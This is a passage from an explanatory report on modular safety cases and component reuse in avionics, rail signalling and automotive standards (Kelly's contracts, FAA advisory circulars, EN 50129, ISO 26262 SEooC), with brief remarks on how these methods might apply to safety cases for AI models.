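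The second rule is to state limits rather than objectives, or in Kelly's informal version, "what you will accept" rather than "what you want". Under the ALARP principle, a limit is the boundary between intolerable and tolerable risk, and an objective is the boundary between tolerable and negligible risk. Suppose an engineer can accept a sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours but would like one that fails once in a million. If the open claim gives only the second figure, a sensor that fails once in 500,000 hours doesn't match, even though it is five times better than the limit. Ideally the author states both figures, so that the supplier knows which one is required.

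The third is to refer to ends rather than means. An application may need the computer to keep other programs out of its memory. If its module requires memory partitioning, any design that provides it will do. If the module requires a particular memory-management chip, the argument no longer holds when the manufacturer discontinues it, even if the replacement is just as good.

All three rules make it more likely that an open claim will be matched, but they do not make it easier to show that the match is safe.

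### Why consistency is hard to check

Assumptions about temperature range are easy to compare because both modules state them in the same units. Most context and evidence is more varied. One module may cite a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out what happens when each part fails. Another may cite a fault tree, which starts from a system failure and works back to its possible causes. The same broken valve can appear in both, and the two analysts may have made different assumptions about how it breaks. To find any discrepancy, somebody has to understand both documents and notice that they overlap.

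Evidence in one module can also conflict with context in another. An analyst may simplify a calculation by treating two components as independent, while a system diagram in another module shows that they share a connection. Software engineers may describe their program as states and the outside events that move it from one state to the next. System engineers describe those events in a different form, and the two descriptions need to agree. Kelly treats each of these as a substantial research problem and doesn't offer a solution to any of them.

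The seven items therefore give reviewers a list of things to compare, but no method for comparing them. This is still better than a safety case whose assumptions are scattered through hundreds of pages. However, without a method, the second step can take more work than the other two combined.

### How a contract stops a change from spreading

When engineers change a system with an undivided safety case, they often have to reassess the whole argument, even if most of it is unaffected, because they have no good way to justify leaving any of it alone. Contracts between modules provide that justification. If a revised module still supports the claims in its contracts, and its context and evidence remain consistent with what the contracts record, the modules on the other side of those contracts need no revision.

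Kelly illustrates this with a small safety case for a computer that runs two applications, A and B. The case has one module for each application, one for the interactions between them and one for the system as a whole.

| Change | Modules that engineers must revise |
|---|---|
| Programmers rewrite application A, which still meets its obligations | A |
| Programmers rewrite A so that it interacts differently with B | A and the interactions module; B is unaffected if the interactions module can still support the same claims |
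| Engineers change the memory management, so that applications can affect each other in new ways | The interactions module, probably A and B, and possibly the whole-system module |

The last change spreads because both applications depend on the memory management. Dividing a safety case into modules limits the effect of a change only where the system's design also limits it. Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, therefore want engineers to consider the safety case while choosing the system's architecture. In their example, a health monitor watches a control loop for signs that it is going wrong. If the monitor relies entirely on checks that the calculation software performs on itself, the engineers need a guarantee from that software and have to revisit it whenever either component changes.

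Kelly also sketched a larger safety case for IMA, with 14 modules. Most cover matters that engineers would ideally settle once for every arrangement, such as the compiler, fault handling and the rules for allowed configurations. Only a few depend on the specific applications. If application A changes but its interface stays the same, engineers revise only one module. If they add a third application, they write one new module and revise two. New hardware affects more modules.

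These numbers are illustrations. Kelly got them by thinking through each change on paper, a technique software architects also use to compare designs before anyone has built them. It can reveal a poor division into modules, but it can't show how much work a real change would save, since revising one module may take longer than revising the other 13 put together.

### Effects that belong to no single part

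A computer could be dangerous even if each of its applications is safe on its own. Suppose three applications each need up to 40% of the processor's time. Any two fit, but all three could need 120%, so an engineer who checked them individually or in pairs would miss the problem.

Engineers can give such effects modules of their own, so Kelly calls it a misconception that a modular safety case cannot deal with them. The 14-module safety case has one module for processor time, memory and other shared resources, and several for interactions between applications.

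The appendix to Kelly's report, an earlier safety argument for avionics by C. H. Pygott, contains examples of what these modules would need to cover. Each is a fault in the timing between programs that may all work as designed. At shutdown, an application that sends data to the engine manager might close first, and the engine could then run up uncontrollably. Two programs might each wait for the other to finish, so that neither ever does. At start-up, a fast program might report a slower one as failed because it has not yet begun to communicate. If this happened only on some flights, the computer could use up much of its spare capacity on faults that did not exist.

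Kelly distinguishes between intended and unintended interactions. If application A is supposed to send a value to application B, engineers need to consider whether A might send the wrong value and whether the connection might corrupt the right one. They can argue about the connection's reliability once for all applications, but they have to consider what A sends to B separately for each pair. Unintended interactions, such as one program overwriting another's memory, are in some ways easier to argue about. If the hardware keeps every program inside its own memory, a single argument can cover even applications that nobody has written yet. Some cases fall between the two, such as when a failed processor "babbles" and disrupts its neighbours through an intended connection.

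The argument about memory works for unknown applications because it depends on a barrier around them, which engineers can design and test in advance, rather than on what the applications do. This is one of the more useful ideas here for anyone who has to write a safety argument about a component they know little about. But the argument covers only the routes that the barrier blocks, so it doesn't cover intended connections, which the designers leave open.

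Dividing the work also creates problems between teams. Kelly warns in *Managing Complex Safety Cases* that the teams responsible for two modules may each assume the other is dealing with a hazard. A team may also put a great deal of effort into one module while a neighbouring module it depends on stays weak. An overall plan for the modules helps to prevent both problems, but someone still has to think of an interaction before assigning it to a module, just as someone had to think of allergic reactions before they could appear in the insulin pump's hazard log.

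### The Industrial Avionics Working Group trial

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium that included BAE Systems and four other aerospace companies, ran the method's first substantial industrial trial with funding from the Ministry of Defence. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) describes the project. The group wrote a modular safety case for the mission computer software of an aircraft that the ministry was buying from BAE Systems. The conventional safety case went ahead in parallel, so the trial posed little risk to the aircraft project. The modular case could replace the conventional one once the technique was mature enough.

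Fenn and colleagues do not name the aircraft, but it was probably the Hawk 128 Advanced Jet Trainer. The group's report numbers contain the letters "AJT", and BAE Systems was developing an open-architecture mission computer for the Hawk 128, according to SpaceWar's *BAE To Provide Mission Computer And Autopilot System For Hawk Trainers* (2005).

The companies wanted to reduce the cost of changes. Their analysis suggested that, for all but the most trivial changes, the cost of certification depended on the size and complexity of the whole system, and often approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. They hoped to make this cost depend on the size of the change instead.

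Kelly's contracts caused difficulties almost immediately. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, which Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues wrote with Kelly, reports three problems with the tables. Engineers were unsure what a table should cover and found it hard to fit in everything they needed. The tables were separate from the GSN diagrams, so a reader of the diagram could not see which claims had contracts. The tables also had no place to explain why one claim supported another. In the example above, the table matches a claim about undesired communication with a claim about partitioning, but an engineer also has to explain why partitioning is enough to prevent undesired communication.

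The symbols for open claims had problems too. An author could mark a claim as undeveloped, but the same mark could mean that another module would support the claim or that the author had not yet worked out how to support it. Naming the supporting module in the diagram was clearer, but the author then had to choose the module in advance and revise the diagram if the choice changed. Away goals had the same drawback. If module A cites a particular claim in module B, a new version of B's argument may force a change to A, which the modules were supposed to prevent.

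The group solved this by turning the contract into a small safety case module with its own GSN diagram. The open claim in module A now refers to the contract, and the contract refers to the supporting claim in module B. If B changes, engineers update the contract and leave A alone. The contract can also include a strategy, a justification and the relevant context, so a reviewer can examine the step from one claim to the other like any other argument. A new symbol distinguishes a claim that will have a contract from one that is merely unfinished.

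The engineers also recorded dependencies in the software itself. For each component, they listed what it guaranteed and what it needed in order to do so, then linked the components into a chain. The simplest example has two:

- Component A provides guarantee G1 if dependency D1 is met.
- Component B provides guarantee G2 if dependencies D2 and D3 are met.
- G1 satisfies D2.

The pair therefore provides G2 if D1 and D3 are met. The engineer can then look for other components to satisfy D1 and D3, and repeat the process for any dependencies those components have. A single missing dependency undermines everything that relies on it. The group looked for dependencies by hand, which they considered adequate for the assurance they needed, but they thought higher-risk systems would require a more formal method.

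They extracted these lists from design documents that stated what each component should do. No such document exists for an AI model's abilities.

Consistency turned out to be as difficult as Kelly had expected. Engineers in different fields describe context in different terms, so checking for a direct match almost never works. For example, the partitioning claim may depend on operating system modes that the engineers who wrote the applications module may know nothing about. The group therefore checked instead whether the supporting claim satisfies the open claim in every situation that the open claim covers. Both sets of assumptions must also be able to be true at the same time.

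To answer this, an engineer must collect context from throughout both arguments. An open claim inherits the context of the claims above it, and a restriction further down may make a supporting claim narrower than it looks, as with partitions p and q. The revised contract has a place to explain why the two fit together, but no procedure for deciding whether they do. Fenn and colleagues describe this as a known and complex problem that needs further work.

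### What the trial did not measure

Neither paper reports a measured saving. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the trial showed that a modular safety case was feasible for this kind of computer. They aimed to lower the cost of later changes, and they support this aim by reasoning about which modules a change would affect. The process for certifying a change was still immature.

The trial was unusually well suited to measuring a saving, because the group had two safety cases for the same software. They could have made the same change to both and compared the hours, including the extra analysis that the modular version required at the start. Without that comparison, the trial is good evidence that engineers can build a modular safety case at full scale, but weak evidence that doing so saves work overall. The people who reported on the trial had also developed the method.

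Fenn and colleagues do not recommend modular safety cases for every system, and suggest considering five things first: which changes are likely, whether anyone will reuse the parts, how modular the design is, how much suppliers will cooperate, and how large and complex the system is. The benefits depend heavily on predicting the changes correctly, because engineers draw the boundaries between modules around the changes they expect. An unexpected change may affect several modules.

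In *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat found further gaps when they applied the group's later process to a system that estimates the fuel level in Scania trucks. They report that it lacked detailed guidelines, or even a clear example, for working out how a change affects the safety case, which was the main purpose of the exercise. They also consider it impractical to give every component its own argument module, because the available evidence and the organisation that produces it may not divide neatly by component. The computer scientist John Rushby, in *Certification Opportunities for IMA*, credits Habli and Kelly with the same general point, that a safety case may not divide along the lines of the system's architecture.

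The method had a clearer attraction for suppliers. Some vendors of components such as operating systems were selling customers a "certification pack", which contained raw evidence but no argument. Kelly compared this to a builder who gives a house buyer a pile of materials and asks them to build the house. The vendor could instead predict which claims customers would need, such as a claim that programs cannot interfere with each other's memory, and supply the arguments and evidence for them as ready-made sections of a safety case.

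The Industrial Avionics Working Group took this further. In its approach, a module about a component often contains no safety claim. The supplier argues only that the component has certain properties and lists what it depends on, without needing to know who will use it. There is no safety argument until an integrator joins the modules and connects those properties to the hazards of a real aircraft. The supplier doesn't have to guess about hazards in a system it has never seen, but it still has to guess which properties will matter there.

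Such a module is less useful if the integrator has to redo most of the evidence. In *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, Graydon and Bate point out that many of the reviews, analyses and tests that developers produce for certification concern one specific system, which makes it hard to write contracts that serve both for choosing a component and for certifying the result. In *Compositional Certification*, Rushby knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed assembling assurance from separately assessed parts, because regulators usually dealt with interactions by examining the whole system and the inside of every component.

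## Approval before the final use is known, in aviation and rail

European railway authorities and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) insist on examining whole systems, but they can accept evidence about a component once and give credit for it in later projects. Each later user must still show that the component suits its new surroundings.

### Three levels of safety case for railway signalling

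EN 50129, the European standard for the safety of electronic signalling equipment, separates claims about a product in general from claims about its use at a particular site. CENELEC's *EN 50129:2003* already covered equipment for any application, equipment for a class of applications, and systems for one specific application. A manufacturer can write a generic product safety case for a device, and a system designer can write a generic application safety case for a standard design that uses it. Each installation needs a specific application safety case.

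The current edition of *Railway Application* (2026), from the European standards body CENELEC, calls for "cross-acceptance", in which national railways accept one another's approvals so that manufacturers do not have to prove the same device safe in every country. This applies only to generic products and generic applications, since the circumstances of a particular junction exist nowhere else.

An axle counter shows how the levels are connected. It has a sensor at each end of a section of track, counts the wheels that enter and leave, and reports the section clear if the numbers match. The manufacturer can test the counting but doesn't know which trains will run over the sensors. The product safety case therefore includes application conditions, the railway term for assumptions of use. At the next level, whoever writes the safety case must show that each condition is met or pass it on as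 a condition of the larger system. The details below are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Standard design for rural single-track lines | One particular line |
|---|---|---|
| The signalling computer treats a missing message as "occupied" | Closed: the designers programmed and tested this | Nothing left to do |
| Every wheel is at least 300 mm in diameter | Passed on: the designers don't know which vehicles will use the line | Closed: engineers check every vehicle and ban a maintenance trolley with 250 mm wheels |
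| Staff reset the counter only when the section is empty | Passed on, with a procedure for checking the section | Closed: the railway adds the procedure to its rule book and trains its signallers |
| Trains travel at no more than 100 km/h | Added by the designers, because level crossings need enough warning time | Closed: the line's speed limit is 80 km/h |

The manufacturer could not have known about the trolley, and the line's engineers might not have known that small wheels were a problem. The written condition connects the two facts, and nobody made such a connection for Ariane 5. But the reset condition now depends on signallers following a rule every time, and an engineer can record the condition as closed even if signallers don't follow the rule.

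Ireland's rail regulator, the Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR), allows a company to prepare a generic application case, supported by a generic product case, as the basis for future projects. Only a case for a specific project can support acceptance. A supplier can therefore do much of the work before any railway orders the system, but cannot put the system into service based on that work alone.

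CENELEC published the current edition in May 2026, and Britain will withdraw the 2018 edition on 31 May 2029. Equipment accepted before then does not necessarily have to meet the new edition, although modifications should where reasonably practicable. CENELEC acknowledges that a modified system may have old parts that comply with one edition and new parts that comply with another. An old approval may therefore predate requirements that a reviewer would apply to a new product, such as those the 2026 edition adds on cybersecurity and software tools.

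### Reusable software in aircraft

Before 2004, the FAA had no procedure for transferring its acceptance of software from one company's project to another's. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) describes how manufacturers negotiated reuse case by case with individual FAA offices. An operating system could not get the FAA's usual authorisation for equipment, because that authorisation applied only to avionics functions and the hardware that performed them.

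In Advisory Circular 20-148, *Reusable Software Components* (2004), the FAA created a procedure for components such as operating systems, software libraries and communication protocols. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to meet the regulations, and companies may propose others. The FAA lists the 2004 version as active, although it refers to DO-178B, a 1992 standard for airborne software since succeeded by DO-178C.

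DO-178B consists of objectives that software developers must meet, many of them about testing and documentation. For each objective, the developer of a reusable component requests full, partial or no credit, and lists the assumptions, the evidence and any work left for the next company. Full credit means that the next company has nothing left to do for that objective. If it has to run even one more test, the developer can claim only partial credit, however good the instructions for that test are. The next company also loses credit for the affected objectives if it breaks an assumption, for example by using a different compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) from the one the developer assumed.

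The FAA writes an acceptance letter only after it has approved a real product that contains the component. The first user goes through a full review, so the acceptance is early only for later users. By then, the component has worked in at least one system.

Along with the letter, the developer must give the next company the requirements, design, source code, test procedures and results, integration instructions, known faults, and an analysis of any behaviour that could harm the user's system. To protect trade secrets, the developer can place some of this, such as the source code, with a third party, but the FAA must still be able to inspect it. The FAA's table of credits and assumptions supplies part of the argument that Kelly found missing from "certification packs", because it links each piece of evidence to an objective and gives the conditions under which the link holds.

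The company must then check every assumption and repeat or complete the work that depends on the new system:

| Work for the next company | Why the earlier result may not apply |
|---|---|
| Timing and memory analysis | Different programs compete for the processor and memory |
| Analysis of how programs affect each other through data and commands | The component has new neighbours |
| Tests of the software on its hardware | The processor or its connections may differ |
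| Tests with unexpected inputs | The new system may send values that the old one never did |
| Review of known faults | A fault that was harmless in one aircraft may be dangerous in another |

The FAA also expects that the developer usually won't be able to show that the component's requirements agree with those of the whole system, or that its design decisions are safe in that system. The accepted component has known properties but no complete safety argument of its own, like the supplier's module in the Industrial Avionics Working Group's approach.

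Two of the FAA's instructions address mistakes made on Ariane 5. Developers and users must identify functions that the new application doesn't need, such as the alignment function on Ariane 5, and explain how those functions will stay switched off. They must also test how the component handles out-of-range values. These instructions would have given the engineers two more chances to find the error, but only if they had used the new trajectory to decide which values to test.

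Any change to the component ends the acceptance. The companies must work out what the change affects, repeat the relevant tests and get the new version accepted as part of another project. The FAA's examples of changes that could affect safety include one that leaves less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time spare. The developer must also keep a list of everyone who uses the component, so that users can learn about faults found elsewhere.

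### Approving a shared computer in stages

Integrated modular avionics (IMA) makes reuse harder because a component may share its computer with programs from several companies. DO-297, an industry standard that RTCA published in 2005, divides approval into stages. The FAA's Advisory Circular 20-170, *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), explains how the regulator applies these stages.

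| DO-297 task | What the applicant must show | Can the FAA issue a letter for reuse? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Module | The computer or operating system provides its services as specified | Yes |
| 2. Application | One program works on the platform and stays within its limits | Yes |
| 3. IMA system | All the programs work together on the platform | No |
| 4. Aircraft | The system works once installed | No |

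Two further tasks cover changes and reuse. The FAA accepts a stage only after accepting the earlier stages it depends on. It won't issue letters for the third and fourth stages, where the unintended interactions that worried Kelly can appear. For example, several programs could each pass the second stage but overload the processor only when they all run together.

The letters are optional, and the FAA normally issues them after it has certified the aircraft. For a component that doesn't depend on the rest of the system, such as an operating system or a general-purpose computing module, it may issue one before then, which is earlier than Advisory Circular 20-148 allows. There must still be an actual certification project, so a supplier can't get a letter for a component that no aircraft is going to use.

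Each letter covers one exact version of the component and a "usage domain", the conditions under which its user may rely on it. The limits can be narrow. Under DO-297, reused software should run on the same hardware and do the same job as before. The FAA points out that the next project will probably use a different processor, because processors quickly become obsolete, and that even a newer chip from the same family counts as different hardware. The company must then show that the software meets all the objectives on the new processor. Vibration tests of the hardware may not carry over either, since equipment vibrates differently in a helicopter than in an aeroplane. The new user must justify every difference in test conditions or repeat the test.

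The FAA released a draft replacement on 4 May 2026 and took comments until 29 May, according to ARSA's *Final Documents/Your Two Cents* (2026), a trade association's list of regulatory documents. The FAA appears not to have issued a final version by early December, which leaves the 2013 circular in force. The FAA's draft, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, would still rely on DO-297 but would explicitly allow a company to develop a platform from assumptions about its use, before anyone has settled the aircraft's functions. The company would write the platform's rules and limits into a user guide, and the applicant would later show that the real system follows them.

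The draft describes three ways to get credit before final integration: building up evidence within a project, reusing components from an earlier one, and using a formal FAA authorisation for the equipment. In the first two, the applicant reviews the evidence and takes full responsibility for it. Component acceptance letters are not among the three. Even a formal authorisation would not establish that the equipment is technically adequate for a particular system. The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)*, also allows certification in stages and credit from equipment authorisations.

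This depends on keeping the programs separate, so that engineers can add one without retesting the others, a property DO-297 calls "composability". Matthews and VanderLeest (2021), in *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, point out that DO-297 predates the use of multicore processors in avionics. On such a processor, programs can run at the same time on different cores and compete for the same memory, so one can slow another down without accessing its data. Separation that engineers considered adequate on one generation of hardware may therefore be inadequate on the next.

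### Little published evidence of savings

In Aviation Week's *LynuxWorks has received an FAA*, LynuxWorks said that acceptance of its operating system would cut the time and cost of developing avionics. More recently, *Safety-Critical Software Integration and Reuse in Avionics* (2026) asserts that modular systems can significantly lower the cost of recertification. Neither claim is a measurement of hours or money saved. The acceptance letters seem to have been rare at first. Wood (2009), in *Jeppesen earns FAA acceptance for electronic charts integration toolkit*, described Jeppesen's as "only the second such" letter, almost five years after the FAA published the circular.

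The FAA expects the first project to take more effort and later ones to take less. If, for example, preparing an operating system for reuse adds 1,000 hours to the first project and saves 400 hours in each later one, the savings exceed the extra work by the third reuse, provided the processor and the software haven't changed by then. The first customer may also pay much of the extra cost while later customers, possibly its competitors, get the savings. The FAA therefore applies the procedure only if all the companies involved agree to it at the start.

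Evidence about missed conditions is also weak. The Ariane 5 failure is the clearest documented example, but it happened outside both schemes and doesn't show how often users of accepted components overlook a condition. Companies have little reason to publish such mistakes when they catch them in time.

### What the reviewer has agreed to

An FAA letter allows the next applicant to use the component without another FAA review of the original evidence if the component is unchanged, the new use falls within the stated limits and nobody has identified a concern. The letter does not commit the FAA to approving the next system, and the FAA can still ask to see the evidence if it has a question it can't resolve in another way.

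The FAA can also cancel a letter under the 2013 circular, for instance if the component contributes to an accident or if its developers turn out to have worked from wrong or incomplete requirements that could make an aircraft less safe. A component built to wrong requirements can pass every test against them and still be unsafe. Cancelling the letter stops new projects from reusing that version but doesn't ground the aircraft that already have it. If those aircraft need a repair, the FAA issues a separate order.

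Railway authorities have more freedom under EN 50129 because CENELEC does not define the approval process they must follow. The standard gives them a common basis for accepting a foreign approval of a generic product, but leaves them to decide how much of the evidence to re-examine.

These approvals all concern components that already exist. The FAA can also agree earlier to the developer's plan for showing that the software meets the standard. Under Advisory Circular 20-148, the developer writes this plan as early as possible, marks uncertain details as preliminary and updates them later. This agreement gives the developer some protection against learning at the end that the FAA wanted a different kind of evidence. It doesn't cover whether the evidence will be good enough, and any departure from the plan needs further discussion.

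A safety case template for an untrained AI model resembles this plan more than it resembles an accepted component. A regulator could agree to the kinds of evidence it will consider and still reject the finished model. However, the FAA also expects the plan to define the software's intended use, its limitations and how it could fail. An operating system developer can specify much of this before writing any code.

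## Safety elements out of context in ISO 26262, from 2011

The FAA writes an acceptance letter only when a component is part of a real aircraft project, but car suppliers often have to develop components without a specific vehicle to design for. A chip maker, for example, may sell one microcontroller to many carmakers and has to design it before most of them have designed their cars. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, therefore includes a procedure for developing a "safety element out of context" (SEooC). The supplier assumes what a future vehicle will require, builds the element to meet those requirements, and gives the carmaker the assumptions to check.

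Carmakers can get a model approved for the road without following ISO 26262, which is not a law. According to ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electronics industry association, they follow it anyway. Most contracts with electronics suppliers call for it, and German law can make a manufacturer pay for damage if it can't prove that it used state-of-the-art methods.

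### Items, elements and ASILs

In ISO 26262, an item is the system or systems that carry out a function of a particular vehicle, such as the complete airbag system of one hatchback. A system has at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator, which acts physically. An element is anything inside an item, from a whole system down to a single hardware part or unit of software, such as the accelerometer from the airbag example.

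A wrong accelerometer reading is harmless on a test bench but can set off an airbag in a moving car, so carmakers begin with the item, meaning the system or systems that perform a function in the vehicle. For each dangerous event, they judge how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the event could cause harm, and how easily the people at risk could avoid that harm. These judgements determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Events rated below A need only ordinary quality management. The carmaker then writes a safety goal for the event and derives requirements from it, first for the item's functions, then for its technical design, and finally for individual hardware and software components.

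An ASIL determines how rigorous the engineers' work must be. The levels in IEC 61508, the industrial standard that ISO 26262 derives from, are probabilities of failure. ISO also attaches some numerical targets to ASILs, but engineers can calculate such figures only for hardware, which wears out. According to ZVEI, a software fault either violates a safety requirement or it doesn't.

The ASIL also affects how much independent checking the item gets. Under ISO's 2012 guideline, a carmaker needs a functional safety assessment if any of the item's safety goals is rated ASIL C or D. It may omit or simplify the assessment if the highest rating is ASIL B, and the guideline has no recommendation for or against an assessment at ASIL A.

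### From assumed requirements to the safety manual

An SEooC supplier has no item to analyse, so it has to guess the results of the carmaker's first steps. If the maker of the accelerometer followed the procedure, it might look like this (the figures are invented for illustration):

| Step | Who does it | For the accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a purpose and surroundings | Supplier | The sensor will serve a front-airbag controller in a passenger car |
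| Assume safety requirements, with ASILs | Supplier | An error of at most 5%, and a warning within 10 milliseconds of an internal fault, both at ASIL D |
| State the assumptions of use | Supplier | The supply stays between 4.5 and 5.5 volts, the mounting is rigid, and the controller ignores readings after a warning |
| Develop the element and verify it against the assumed requirements | Supplier | Bench tests across the voltage range on a rigid mounting |
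| Issue the safety manual | Supplier | A document with the assumed requirements, the assumptions of use and the installation instructions |
| Check each assumption in the real vehicle | Integrator | Engineers compare the car's requirements with the assumed ones, measure the voltage and test the mounting |

Besides assumed safety requirements, which are the supplier's guesses about what the element will have to do, a supplier states assumptions of use, which are conditions that the rest of the car must meet. Suppliers often discover these conditions during their own safety analysis, when they find a failure that they can't prevent from inside the element. ZVEI gives the example of software for a steering lock, which must never engage while the car is moving. The software gets the car's speed from another computer, and a false reading of zero could lock the wheel on a motorway. The software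 can check that the message arrived intact before accepting a zero, but this check can't detect that the other computer sent the wrong speed. The developers therefore have to require a speed signal that meets ASIL D.

The supplier writes a safety case for the element, but it covers only the first of three claims that the carmaker needs:

1. If the assumptions of use hold, the element meets the assumed requirements.
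2. The assumptions of use hold in this car.
3. The assumed requirements cover everything that this car requires of the element.

The integrator has to establish the other two. If all three are true, the element fulfils its role in this car, though the car's own requirements could still be wrong.

Typical SEooCs include microcontrollers and the software that handles communication between a car's computers. ZVEI warns that companies deciding to buy an SEooC can easily overlook the integrator's share of the work. The safety manual may require the integrator to carry out tests and checks, and the integrator has to justify any departure from its instructions.

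### When an assumption fails

Suppose the only free space for the accelerometer in a new van is on a thin panel that vibrates. This breaks the assumption of a rigid mounting. ZVEI gives the integrator two choices, to treat the element as unsuitable or to add safety measures. Ruiz López, in *A Harmonized Compositional Assurance Approach for Safety-Critical Systems*, describes a third, which is to modify the element or its documents after an impact analysis. For the van, the choices might be:

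- **Reject the element.** The carmaker buys a different sensor whose supplier has tested it on flexible mountings.
- **Add a measure.** Engineers stiffen the panel with a bracket, or program the airbag controller to compare the reading with one from a second sensor elsewhere in the van.
- **Change the element.** The supplier adds a filter that removes the vibration from the signal. Engineers first work out which requirements, tests and parts of the safety case the change affects, and then redo those. A filter delays the signal, so they would have to check again how quickly the sensor detects a crash.

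The third choice can reduce the benefit of reuse for the supplier, which may have to maintain two versions of the sensor. Adding a measure leaves the element unchanged, and the measure can be simple. For example, software can reject a speed of 0 km/h if the previous message, 20 milliseconds earlier, gave 100 km/h. But whoever adds the check must develop it as carefully as the requirement it supports.

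The safety requirements that the supplier assumed may also differ from the van's. If the supplier assumed ASIL B and the van needs ASIL D, the sensor may work perfectly and still lack the evidence that the carmaker needs. If the van has a safety requirement that the supplier never considered, the carmaker has to meet it in some other part of the design.

### Functions the vehicle does not need

A supplier that wants many customers will include functions that any one of them may not need. To the supplier, these are tested and useful features. To the integrator, they are unwanted code in a safety-related system, like the alignment function that caused the loss of the first Ariane 5. ISO 26262 lets the integrator keep such functions if it can ensure that they stay inactive. ZVEI suggests several ways to do this:

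- monitor the order in which the program executes its instructions
- check that the application calls only the interface functions it needs, with correct values
- have the compiler leave out library functions that nothing calls
- measure which of the element's functions run during tests

The integrator could also ask for a custom version without the unwanted code, an approach ZVEI associates with aviation. The drawback, according to ZVEI, is that the custom version would no longer share the qualification that the common version has gained from use in many projects. If the integrator keeps the common version, it must argue that the benefits outweigh those of a custom one.

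These methods are designed to stop accidental calls. Measuring what runs during tests also can't show what will run in untested situations, which is a reason to keep monitoring the program in the finished car.

### Software that already exists

The SEooC procedure is for elements that a supplier develops for reuse from the start. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, distinguish it from two other routes in ISO 26262:

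| Route | History of the part | Main support for using it again |
|---|---|---|
| SEooC | Developed under ISO 26262 for vehicles not yet known | The supplier's safety case and a check of each assumption |
| Qualified software | Already exists, perhaps without any plan for reuse or any use of ISO 26262 | Qualification of the finished software for its new use |
| Proven in use | Has already served in a vehicle | Its record there and an analysis of what has changed |

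Ruiz López regards the SEooC and proven-in-use routes as complementary. Engineers can compare the vehicle a proven-in-use part came from with the one it is going into. An SEooC is developed for a hypothetical vehicle, so they can compare only its written assumptions with the real one.

Carmakers increasingly want to use large pieces of software, such as operating systems, that were written without ISO 26262 in mind. In January 2024, ISO published a specification for using such software, ISO/PAS 8926, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements*. It covers commercial or custom software that is already available and was not built to order or under ISO 26262.

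Under the final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), the integrator classifies such software by its complexity and by the uncertainty about how its developers worked. A poor or unknown process makes design faults more likely, and complexity makes them harder to find. The classification determines whether the existing procedure for qualifying software applies or the integrator must plan extra safety activities. For the more demanding class, these include evaluating whether the software suits its new role and verifying how the project uses it. Any claim applies only to one version and configuration.

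The draft also lets a company set an upper limit on complexity, beyond which the software becomes unmanageable and its use is not recommended. It defines complexity as the degree to which software is difficult to understand and verify. A frontier AI model would be very difficult to understand and verify, though ISO has a separate specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

### An arm-positioning component for two wheel loaders

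In 2015, Šljivo and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden used a wheel loader to show how a supplier could write an SEooC's assumptions as contracts. A wheel loader is a construction machine that lifts material in a bucket on a hydraulic arm. Their component is software that moves the arm to a recorded position when the operator presses a button. It reads an angle sensor on the arm, the machine's speed and the position of the operator's control lever, and sends a flow command to the hydraulics.

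The safety analysis starts from two assumed hazards. The arm might move unintentionally, endangering bystanders and other traffic on a public road. The hydraulics might also leak, and oil under high pressure can form a mist that catches fire on a hot surface. Six assumed safety requirements were derived from these hazards. Whenever the component must switch off, its safe state is to become inactive and set the flow to zero.

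| Assumed requirement | ASIL |
|---|---|
| Switch off at high speed | B |
| Stop the arm within ±0.04 radians of the recorded position | B |
| Switch off if an input is erroneous | B |
| Switch off if the movement takes longer than the arm's maximum raise time | A |
| Never start inadvertently | B |
| Switch off while the operator is moving the arm by hand | B |

They then wrote six contracts to support these requirements. A strong contract must hold in every machine that uses the component, while a weak contract needs to hold only in some of them, and its guarantee applies only in those machines.

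| Contract | Type | What the machine must provide | What the component then guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Strong | A speed limit set between 0 and 20 km/h | It switches off above the limit |
| Input | Strong | A lever signal within ±1 radian | It switches off if an input is outside its possible range or the lever is not at zero |
| Watchdog | Strong | A time limit between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's raise time | It switches off if it runs for longer than the limit |
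| Correct values | Weak | No wrong values from the angle sensor or the recorded position | No wrong values in the flow command |
| No false start | Weak | No button signal without a press, and no missing lever signal | No command to move that nobody requested |
| Accuracy | Weak | Limits on the errors of the sensor, the hydraulics and the recorded position | The arm stops within ±0.04 radians of the recorded position |

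The input and correct-values contracts show why a supplier might need both types. The arm's angle is always between 0 and 3 radians. If the sensor reports 4 radians, the component can detect the error by itself, so the supplier can promise to catch it in any machine. If the sensor reports 1.5 radians when the arm is at 1.2, the component cannot detect the error. The supplier can then promise a correct command only in a machine where somebody else has ensured that the sensor is right.

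A strong contract is a pair ⟨A, G⟩ and a weak contract is a pair ⟨B, H⟩, where A and B are assumptions and G and H are guarantees. The integrator must make every A true before using the component, and then gets every G. For each weak contract, the integrator gets H if B is also true. Šljivo and colleagues describe a system by a set of variables and allow a component's assumptions to refer only to variables that belong to other components. The supplier can therefore make assumptions about the sensor, the hydraulics and the machine, but not about its own software. Anyone writing contracts for an untrained AI model would also have to make assumptions about the model's own variables, which this format doesn't allow.

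### How the errors add up

The accuracy contract allows an error of 0.02 radians in the angle sensor and 0.01 in the movement of the hydraulics, and none in the recorded position. The component's own command may be wrong by 0.01 radians. In the worst case, all the errors push the arm in the same direction:

0.02 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.04 radians

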